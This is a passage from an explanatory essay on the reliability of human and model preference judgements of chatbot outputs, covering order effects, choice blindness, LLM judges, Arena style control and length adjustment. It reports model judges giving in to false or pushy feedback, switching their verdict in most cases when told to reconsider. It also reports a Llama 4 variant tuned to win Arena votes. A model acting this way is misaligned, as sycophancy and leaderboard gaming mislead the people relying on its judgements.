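But the two panels gave the higher average score to the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. To interpret this number, one needs to know how often two panels of readers would agree with each other, which the experiment didn't test. A rough calculation is possible. If two sets of normally distributed differences have a correlation of ρ, they have the same sign with probability

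1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If both panels measured the same quality, and differences between responses were as reliable as the scores themselves, ρ would be √(0.81 × 0.74), or 0.77, and the panels would agree on about 78% of prompts. The true benchmark must be lower, because some prompts get two good responses and others get two bad ones. This variation between prompts makes the scores more reliable but doesn't help the panels choose between two responses to the same prompt.

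Other results suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. The average effect of the medium was close to zero, but a statistical model fitted the data significantly better when it allowed that effect to differ from prompt to prompt. The winner also changed on 68% of the 40 prompts that make sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the rest. Noise alone would change the winner at most about half the time. With 40 prompts, though, a figure at least as far from half as 68% would arise by chance in about one sample in 25.

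Listeners also scored the two responses closer together. When they chose a winner, the scores were 28 points apart on average, compared with 42 for readers. A developer who treats every gap below some fixed number as a tie would therefore discard more of the listeners' real preferences. A more expressive voice brought their gap closer to the readers'. Longer responses got higher scores in both media, but the effect was somewhat weaker in speech, and that difference was barely significant. In their comments, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers wrote more about detail.

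Both panels can be right. Readers can skim a long list, but listeners have to sit through it, so the same words can be more useful on a page than read aloud. Readers' votes may therefore be valid for a text assistant but poor evidence about a voice assistant. All the responses were written to be read, and responses written for speech might give different results.

### Order

An effect of the order of the outputs can't be defended in the same way. Broukhim and colleagues randomized the order and found that the second response scored about 2.6 points higher than the first, in both media. Winners and losers were typically 28 or 42 points apart, so the order should matter mainly on close pairs. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of models in several languages, repeated a random 10% of the pairs with the options reversed. People's verdicts stayed the same in over 90% of cases on average.

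Order can have a much larger effect when people have nothing else to choose by. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. A rater comparing two nearly identical outputs from one model is in a similar situation. Randomizing the order keeps the effect from favouring either output overall, but each affected vote still reflects position rather than preference.

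### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters of language model outputs would defend choices they had never made. The method comes from a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who secretly swapped photographs after people had chosen the more attractive of two faces. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

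Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each judged 20 pairs of responses from the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written justification. Four of the ten times, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't include the other response.

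Participants did not object to 91.0% of the 200 swaps, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. In one example, a participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

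Two language models classified the justifications, and they counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said she had not chosen that response. Criticizing the response was not enough. Eleven people objected to at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. These 20 people were the 40% of participants who showed some awareness. Even the people who described the swaps in the questionnaire had not objected to most of them.

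The experiment doesn't test whether the participants had preferences. A participant had just read two unfamiliar texts on the same subject, and both would look familiar on the next page. To notice the swap, she had to remember which one she had clicked on. She could have had good reasons for her choice, and would perhaps have made it again every time, but still have forgotten it once the task was done. People forget plenty of well-reasoned decisions, especially when nothing depends on them.

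She could also have noticed and said nothing. The heading stated that she had chosen this response, and a paid worker might assume she had misclicked or decide that complaining wasn't worth the trouble. The nine people who spoke up only in the questionnaire fit this explanation, although the questionnaire may have prompted some of them to work out what had happened.

The justifications contain some evidence that participants did have preferences. Sometimes a participant didn't object to the swap, but gave reasons that matched the response she had originally chosen and not the one on the screen, so part of her original judgement must have survived. Other justifications drew entirely on the swapped response, as in the Lucifer example, and the rest were too vague to trace to either.

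Weak preferences probably also contributed. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely above chance, which suggests that many pairs were close or that people read them quickly. Showing participants both responses again after the swap and asking for a second choice would better test whether they had a preference. A rater who returned to her original choice would have had a preference and forgotten it, while one who switched to the other response would have formed a new preference from the false feedback, which Wu notes has happened in experiments with faces.

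The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference data. An ordinary annotation platform records the choice at the click, before anyone could swap anything, so failing to notice a later swap doesn't make that record wrong. (Wu separately tested what happens to reward models when labels really are wrong.) But the experiment does mean that a developer can't assume a fluent justification written after a vote gives the real reason for it, and that a page asking raters to confirm their earlier choices would catch few mistakes.

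### Ratings and direct comparisons

Slovic's gamblers often chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. The equivalent for language models is to score outputs one at a time and then compare them directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Crowdworkers either scored single responses from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the scores into preferences. They also gave GPT-3.5 the same two tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

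| Outcome of the two methods | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie both times | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods gave different results on about 59% of pairs when people judged and 58% when GPT-3.5 did. Most of these disagreements involved a tie. When both methods produced a winner from people's judgments, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with half expected by chance. Kappa across all results is only about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

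The figure for people overstates the effect of the question. Thirteen workers did all the scoring and another 13 did all the comparing, so differences between people are mixed up with differences between methods. The researchers didn't measure how often two panels using the same method would disagree. In a third procedure, workers saw two responses together and scored both from 1 to 7. Preferences from these scores disagreed with those from the single-response scores on 58% of pairs, about as often as scores and choices disagreed. Seeing the responses side by side may change people's scores that much, or any two small panels may disagree this often on such similar responses.

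Disagreement was much lower in the PRISM follow-up. The same people ranked and rated conversations in one sitting, and they put about 79% of pairs in the same order with both methods.

Differences between raters can't explain GPT-3.5's inconsistency, because the same model answered both kinds of question. But it gave most responses a 5 or a 6, which produced many tied scores, and the researchers also recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of a smaller sample.

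The evaluation method can affect which system appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results directly with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored responses separately, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the score-trained model's was 5.0. With 553 prompts, that last difference is too small to show which was better, so the safest conclusion is that the comparison-trained model's clear advantage under direct comparison disappeared under separate scoring.

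An earlier question can also change the answer to a later one. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from people who had first checked an output for a list of errors with scores from people who had never seen the list. In nearly every case, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors. This may well be an improvement if it makes raters consider accuracy before they decide, but it also means that the form's designer has influenced what raters count as quality.

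Later experiments have mostly used language models as raters. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave weaker outputs irrelevant features that the judging model favoured. This reversed about 35% of judgements when the model compared outputs directly, but only 9% when it scored them separately. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found a similar weakness using examples designed to mislead. Its judge was right 52% of the time when it scored outputs separately and 36% when it compared them, or 40% when it reasoned step by step before comparing. Placing two outputs side by side makes small differences easier to see, which helps when the differences matter but also makes the judge easier to mislead with planted ones.

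### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are easier to experiment on because one can ask them the same question thousands of times. Their sensitivity to order varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) presented every pair in both orders. Across 27 runs with different models and materials, order decided the outcome for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. The order of the possible answers matters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the five score descriptions in a grading rubric and found that one model too often picked whichever came first, and another whichever came last. Balancing the positions brought the scores closer to people's in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the most biased models.

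In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested several such effects on three systems, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, which return a choice or score with probabilities but no explanation. They collected 702,000 judgements of humour, helpfulness and summaries without altering the texts themselves. The table shows the average change in the probability of choosing a text for pairs of jokes and other short humorous texts.

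| Change | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the list instead of second | −2.3 points | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| Labelled B instead of A | +3.9 | −8.6 | −1.5 |
| Attributed to a human instead of an AI | +7.0 | +3.6 | +9.0 |
| Supposedly preferred by 80% of readers instead of 20% | +13.5 | +4.8 | +27.8 |

Reversing the claim about readers changed Perplexity Decider's choice on 40% of these pairs. Someone predicting what readers find funny could sensibly use such a claim, but the instructions were to judge only the texts. The effects also differ between tasks. Clef Flash favoured the label A for humour and B for summaries, and attributing a summary to a human raised the model's probability of choosing it by 32 points.

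Asking which of two texts is worse should reveal the same preference as asking which is better. But when Clef Flash was asked for the worse summary instead of the better one, its agreement with human preferences fell from 74% to about 51%, which is roughly chance. Changing the rating scale raised or lowered the scores but often didn't change the texts' ranking, so a fixed pass mark is riskier than a ranking.

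These same systems rarely changed their choices when the request was identical. Perplexity Decider reversed at most 0.08% of its choices, and the other two reversed between 1.7% and 3.2%. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, Jev chose the same winner in 98.6% of repeated requests but changed its choice in nearly 9% of pairs when the order was reversed. Repeating an identical request therefore reveals little about a model judge's validity, because the same irrelevant cue is present every time.

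Model judges can share a human bias and exaggerate it. In the experiment with Queneau's styles, reversing the labels moved the choices of 13 language models by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people, and the effect persisted under the neutral labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain-prose versions of 30 responses with Markdown versions, which added headings, bullets and bold text. Four of five model judges chose Markdown 17 to 40 points more often than people did. People chose it 57% of the time, but that figure comes from only two annotators, one of whom split 14 to 16 and may have clicked at random. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also changed one feature at a time and found that model judges differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness.

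Wu ran a version of the choice-blindness experiment on 15 models released by 2025. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, Wu thanked it in the next message for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The first answer was still in the text that the model received, so the experiment doesn't really test memory. When that answer gave the choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%.

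In another condition, the message stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Even with this correct reminder, the median model switched 91.4% of the time, across the 13 models with valid data for this condition.

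## Statistical analyses of votes and released datasets

Experiments can show whether a single feature, such as an answer's tone, changes people's choices, but most involve small groups and prompts that researchers picked. Public ranking sites have collected millions of votes on answers to prompts that users wrote themselves. The two answers in each vote differ in nearly every way at once, so researchers use regression to estimate how strongly each feature correlates with winning.

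### How public arenas collect votes

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. She can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that Arena had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025. In the 128,850 English-language comparisons that the paper analyses, visitors picked a winner in 68%, declared a tie in 17% and marked both answers as bad in 15%. A third of these prompts asked for writing or practical guidance.

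The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking rewards anything that wins votes, including longer answers and more headings.

### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, proposed an adjustment called style control in *Does style matter?* The adjustment kept one coefficient β for each model and added one coefficient γ for each of four style features: length in tokens (words or parts of words), headers, list items and bold text.

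P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature. It is the relative difference, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), after standardization, where f is the amount of the feature in an answer. A gap of 20 tokens gives a relative difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. When the two answers match in style, every z is about zero and only the model scores count. Style control ranks models by these adjusted scores.

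| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Adjusting for it and for formatting moved several well-known models of the time, some of which shared a rank:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
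|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. The length coefficient was 0.2381. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Arena's method to votes on models that AI agents had trained. In *RSI Arena*, they explain that one unit of z is one standard deviation of the relative difference and that the style coefficients are in natural log-odds. One extra unit of length therefore multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.2381), or 1.27. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an answer one unit longer wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2381)),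 or about 56%.

How much extra text this takes depends on how widely answer lengths vary on the site. If the standard deviation were 0.3, one unit would mean an answer almost twice as long as its rival. The two necklace answers in MultiPref, with 356 and 53 words, would be 2.5 units apart, and the longer one would win 64% of the time if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Extra length could raise that figure to at most 69%, because the relative difference can't exceed 1.

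A small advantage in every contest raises a model's rating. On Arena's rating scale, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 0.2381 corresponds to 41 points. A model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals' would therefore lose about 41 points under style control.

Tone had much smaller coefficients than length, between −0.04 and 0.03. The raw win rates show larger differences, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the very positive answers, so they partly reflect how good those models were. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because some users ask a model to insult them.

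The new adjustment lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena said that month, in a statement quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Style control became the default view of the ranking in May 2025.

### Features that occur together

Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, which makes the separate coefficients hard to interpret. If every extra unit of length came with one extra unit of bold text, coefficients of 0.2 for length and 0 for bold would predict the same votes as 0 for length and 0.2 for bold. Real features overlap less than this, so the regression produces separate estimates, but they can shift a lot when researchers add another feature. In the 2024 analysis, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression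 included length.

The largest recent study of the problem, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The study measured only the text that users could see when they voted, and added features of language such as readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. It measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, because long texts repeat more words and would otherwise look less varied.

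| Feature | Only this feature | All formatting features | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Each percentage is the change in the odds of winning for one standard deviation of difference, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. If both answers were otherwise equally likely to win, a 16.8% increase in the odds would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and an 8.3% increase would raise it to 52%. These figures are not comparable with Arena's coefficients because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the plain difference between the two answers rather than the relative one.

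Bold text and varied vocabulary were clearly associated with winning in every version of the analysis, while the association with lists almost disappeared. Varied vocabulary is almost unrelated to length in these data, so its coefficient is easier to separate from the others. The coefficient may still reflect something other than good writing, because an answer full of specific technical terms also has a varied vocabulary, and voters may have liked its precision.

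The change in ranking depends on which features the researchers include. Adjusting for formatting alone left the scores of the 116 models close to the originals, with a correlation of 0.985, although one model fell 24 places. The full adjustment, which adds length and language, moved 36 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. But the added features raised the share of votes that the regression classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Two regressions can therefore fit the votes almost equally well and still rank some models very differently, because they attribute different shares of a model's success to its style.

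The estimates in *RSI Arena* were also unstable. The site held two rounds of voting within a few weeks, with new versions of the models in the second. The length coefficient rose from 0.17 to 0.39, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The margins of error are wide, with only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The first round's win rates are easier to interpret. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall, 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

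Overlap between features can also make one of them look irrelevant. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes votes by clinicians on answers to their own medical questions. Preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters and rejected ones 3,804, but the length coefficient was close to zero once the analysis included lists and bold text. The paper concludes that length adds little to perceived quality. That may be right, but the coefficients for lists and bold text could instead have absorbed the effect of length. Controlling for style hardly affects the paper's ranking, since scores with and without it have a correlation of 0.96.

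A single coefficient also averages over different tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts by keywords and found that answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 39% higher odds of winning when the prompt asked for advice, 35% for summaries and 15% for writing. The estimate for translations was slightly negative, but that could be chance. The sorting was rough and left about a third of the prompts unclassified. Caoui let tastes vary with the content of the prompt and found a similar result for Arena, where formatting raised an answer's appeal most when users wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in maths and coding but counted against most answers that gave practical guidance. Visitors therefore seem to reward formatting more where it could help a reader find the main points.

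### Votes inside ongoing conversations

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, instead collects votes in its own chat application. People talk with a model of their choice, and the software occasionally offers a comparison between that model and another. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users can decline before seeing either answer. If they vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer, so a careless choice has a small downside for them.

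Voters preferred longer answers here too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the remaining 13% or so were ties, the longer answer won 77% of the decided votes. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Scale AI also adjusted for loading time and found that slower answers did better, and it suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. On Arena, Caoui found that visitors liked reasoning models less than other models with the same benchmark scores. He attributes this to their slowness, which would be the opposite effect, but the Arena data don't record how long users waited for each answer.

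Loading time illustrates the risk of adjusting for too much. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. This model is slow because it does more computation before answering. If the extra computation improves its answers, the adjustment removes part of that improvement from its score.

### Finding features without choosing them in advance

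Style control can only adjust for features that researchers choose in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the features instead. They applied it to seven preference datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to represent this difference. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and a sparse one may use only a few of its features at a time. Here it had 32 features for each dataset and used about four per pair of answers.

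At this stage each feature is only a number without a label. A language model reads five pairs on which the feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its judgements match the feature's values better than chance. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the votes, holding the difference in length constant.

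Movva and colleagues compared these features with an ordinary reward model using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The readable features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average across datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A few differences that one can name therefore account for much of what is predictable about these votes. The reward model was far from perfect, which is unsurprising when people disagree with each other and with themselves.

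The same feature can make a response more likely to win in one dataset and less likely in another. On Reddit, informal language raised the predicted win rate by 7 percentage points, and a witty one-liner in place of advice raised it by 3. Arena's visitors also liked informality and jokes, but Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers and the paid participants in PRISM disliked both.

This contrast may reflect the setting rather than a difference in people's sense of humour. Reddit users upvote comments written for a public thread, where a joke can entertain any reader, whereas someone who asks an assistant for help wants an answer. The same person could upvote a joke on Reddit and reject it as a paid rater without any change in her tastes. If a developer mixes these datasets without labelling their source, the setting of each judgement becomes hidden context.

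A feature's name can also mislead readers about why annotators voted as they did. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture different values, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points. The annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers, since Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize an emphasis on sustainability even where it is relevant.

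Votes also can't reveal a preference about something that doesn't vary among the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took answers from 21 models, which differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in content. Even if the same people had voted in both, the two datasets would have measured different preferences.

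Community Alignment records which annotator judged each conversation, and many annotators judged enough conversations to allow a test of individual taste. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary from person to person. People varied most, by far, in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one taste from 16 of a person's conversations slightly improved predictions of that person's choices in other conversations, raising AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points. Because the taste carried over to new prompts, this is more direct evidence of stable taste than a researcher's guess about why two raters disagreed. The small gain suggests that a taste for paragraphs determines few individual votes.

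### Whether to adjust for length

Longer answers might win for several reasons, and style control is appropriate for only some of them. Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time, a lead of 0.405 in log-odds, and X's answers are typically one unit longer. With the Arena coefficient, style control attributes 0.238 of that lead to length and the remaining 0.167 to the model, so X's adjusted win rate is 54%.

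If voters mistake extra length for effort or knowledge, X wins some votes that its answers don't deserve, and 54% is the better estimate of its quality. If the extra text contains useful steps or warnings, voters are right to prefer it, and 60% is the better estimate. When the extra text is partly padding and partly useful detail, the right figure is somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the votes alone.

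Better models might also happen to write more, even if voters don't care about length. If X is equally strong on every prompt, its own coefficient in the regression absorbs its strength and the length coefficient comes out near zero, so the adjustment does no harm. But X may write more on the subjects it knows best. Its longer answers would then win more often because they are more accurate, and the length coefficient would include some of the effect of that accuracy. LMSYS acknowledges a similar problem with step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and better.

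Researchers describe the role of length differently. LMSYS calls it a confounder, which influences both the cause and the outcome under study. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call it a mediator, a step on the path from the cause to the outcome. The right term depends on the question. In a ranking, the model is the cause and the vote is the outcome. Length is a mediator because it depends on the model, and adjusting for it deliberately leaves out one way the model wins votes. If the question is whether length sways voters, length is the cause, and content quality is a confounder because it can affect both length and the vote. The regression measures that quality only as an average for each model, so its length coefficient is a poor estimate of how padding an answer would affect the vote.

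AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model. To adjust for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction, then set the length term to zero. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

They also told the same models to write longer or shorter answers. GPT-4's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it had to be concise to 64.3% when it had to give as much detail as possible. Because the model was the same, the judge can't merely have been recognising a stronger model by its longer answers, though it may have rewarded the extra content as well as the extra words. After the adjustment, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

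The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking reflected people's unadjusted votes. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favored length more than people's votes did. It doesn't show that people value length too much, so it doesn't support length control in general, although it is sometimes taken to do so.

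Length control can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only some of its best ones at full length. A simple version of the adjustment then attributed the bad results to the answers' short length and raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%. Researchers continue to use such controls with model judges. For example, *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applies the length adjustment built into *Arena-Hard-v2*.

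On Compar:IA, rankings adjusted for style agreed no better with tests of capability than the raw ranking did. One might expect better agreement if style were mostly a distraction. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, compared with 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The first drop is well within chance, and the second could be chance too. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between progress on benchmarks and people's ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. These comparisons do not support the idea that style control uncovers capability, but most of the benchmarks test maths, science or coding, and a model can improve its advice without improving on any of them.

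In the first round of *RSI Arena*, one model's median answer was 61 tokens long, and people rated the model last. The AI agent that had trained it then received the votes and trained it further, and the median rose to 508 tokens. Its style-adjusted score went from 207 points behind a reference model that took part in both rounds to 35 points behind. The new answers were probably more complete, since the gain remained after adjusting for length, but the adjustment may have been too weak for such extreme differences. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

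Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw ranking is the better guide to which model visitors would choose. The adjusted ranking helps show how much a model's position depends on its style, but calling it a ranking of substance assumes style adds nothing of value.

### Volunteers and paid annotators

Arena votes have an advantage for open-ended tasks because the voter usually wrote the prompt. Someone who asks whether to buy a gold or silver necklace knows her budget and who will wear it, while a paid rater has to guess. Volunteers can also leave without voting, so they have less reason than a paid rater to pick an answer when they have no preference. As a result, the recorded votes probably overstate how often people care which answer they get.

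Payment and other people's prompts don't have to go together, however. PRISM paid its participants and let them write their own prompts.

Volunteers differ from typical users. Caoui describes Arena's visitors as mainly researchers, engineers and other enthusiasts. Maths and coding made up 21% of their English prompts, while the share of such prompts on ChatGPT fell from 12% to 5% between 2024 and 2025. Among SEAL Showdown's users, 89% had been to college and the median age was 31. Researchers can reweight the kinds of prompt to match ordinary use, but this doesn't correct for differences in taste, such as those between engineers and typical users in travel advice.

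An open site also gives voters no instructions on what counts as better. On Arena, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, more than any other feature Movva and colleagues found. Many of the refused requests were for harmful or sexual content. A user who makes such a request is the best judge of whether she got what she wanted, but not of whether a model should provide it. Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs of answers made a reward model much better at recognising safe answers, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

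The greatest loss is information about the voters. Usually only one person judges each pair, so researchers cannot calculate agreement between voters. Compar:IA's public data contain no user identifiers, and Arena's 2025 data identify a user only within one session, so researchers cannot follow a person's tastes over time, as they could with Community Alignment's annotators.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the content the same, which could show whether formatting itself wins votes.

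## Comparisons with experts and with later outcomes

Both the raw and the style-adjusted rankings come from votes, so comparing them can't show whether the voters were right. Checking that requires a standard outside the votes, which psychologists call a criterion. A measurement has criterion validity to the extent that it agrees with the criterion. For example, an entrance exam has criterion validity if students with higher marks later get better degrees.

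Even when a preference is stable and widely shared, the preferred advice can lead to poor outcomes. Most people might consistently prefer the same advice about buying a necklace, but the advice is poor if those who follow it buy necklaces that nobody wears.

A weak correlation with the criterion doesn't prove that votes are invalid, however, because random error in either measurement lowers it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the votes × reliability of the criterion)

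Votes with a reliability of 0.8 and expert scores with a reliability of 0.5 will correlate at only about 0.63, even if they measure exactly the same quality.

### Choosing a criterion

Answers to a maths problem can be checked against the correct answer, but answers to the necklace question could be judged by a jeweller's opinion, the buyer's satisfaction a month later or how often the recipient wears the gift. These criteria might favour different answers, and experiments can't show which should count.

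The experts researchers often turn to have preferences of their own. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, 190 professional financial advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. The advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto the clients, particularly when they recommended riskier portfolios. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, but this did little to reduce long-term volatility. Scoring the models by their agreement with the advisers would partly measure whether the models shared the advisers' appetite for risk.

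Later outcomes don't depend on an expert's taste, but they have many causes, and someone still has to decide which outcomes matter. Investments produce returns that anyone can calculate, but poems have no obvious equivalent, so most studies of creative writing use trained readers.

### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same pairs of texts to trained and untrained readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for 30 living authors by training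 it further on each author's complete works.

Readers saw two unlabeled excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine. They chose either the better written excerpt or, when also shown a passage by the real author, the one closer to that author's style. Each pair went to three of the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and to 19 or 21 of 516 college-educated readers recruited online.

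| Question and readers | Chose the prompted model | Kappa | Chose the fine-tuned model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, MFA readers | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality, general readers | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Style, MFA readers | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Style, general readers | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

The paper reports these preferences as odds ratios, which make them look stronger. On style, the ratio for the fine-tuned model among MFA readers was 8.16. In a forced choice, every win for one text is a loss for the other, so this ratio is the square of the odds of winning. Those odds are therefore about 2.9, or 74 wins for every 26 losses. The same calculation gives the table's percentages for the prompted models.

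On the quality of the prompted excerpts, MFA readers chose the machine 27% of the time and general readers 57%. General readers may have been less careful, since they showed little agreement with each other and earned about $15 an hour, while MFA readers earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality. But careless errors pull a result towards 50% and would not normally move it past that point, so the two groups must have wanted somewhat different things.

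The general readers' average was also more reliable than their individual votes. If we treat kappa as a correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.62 for a panel of 19 general readers and 0.68 for a panel of three MFA readers. The two panels were about equally reliable, although they favoured opposite sides.

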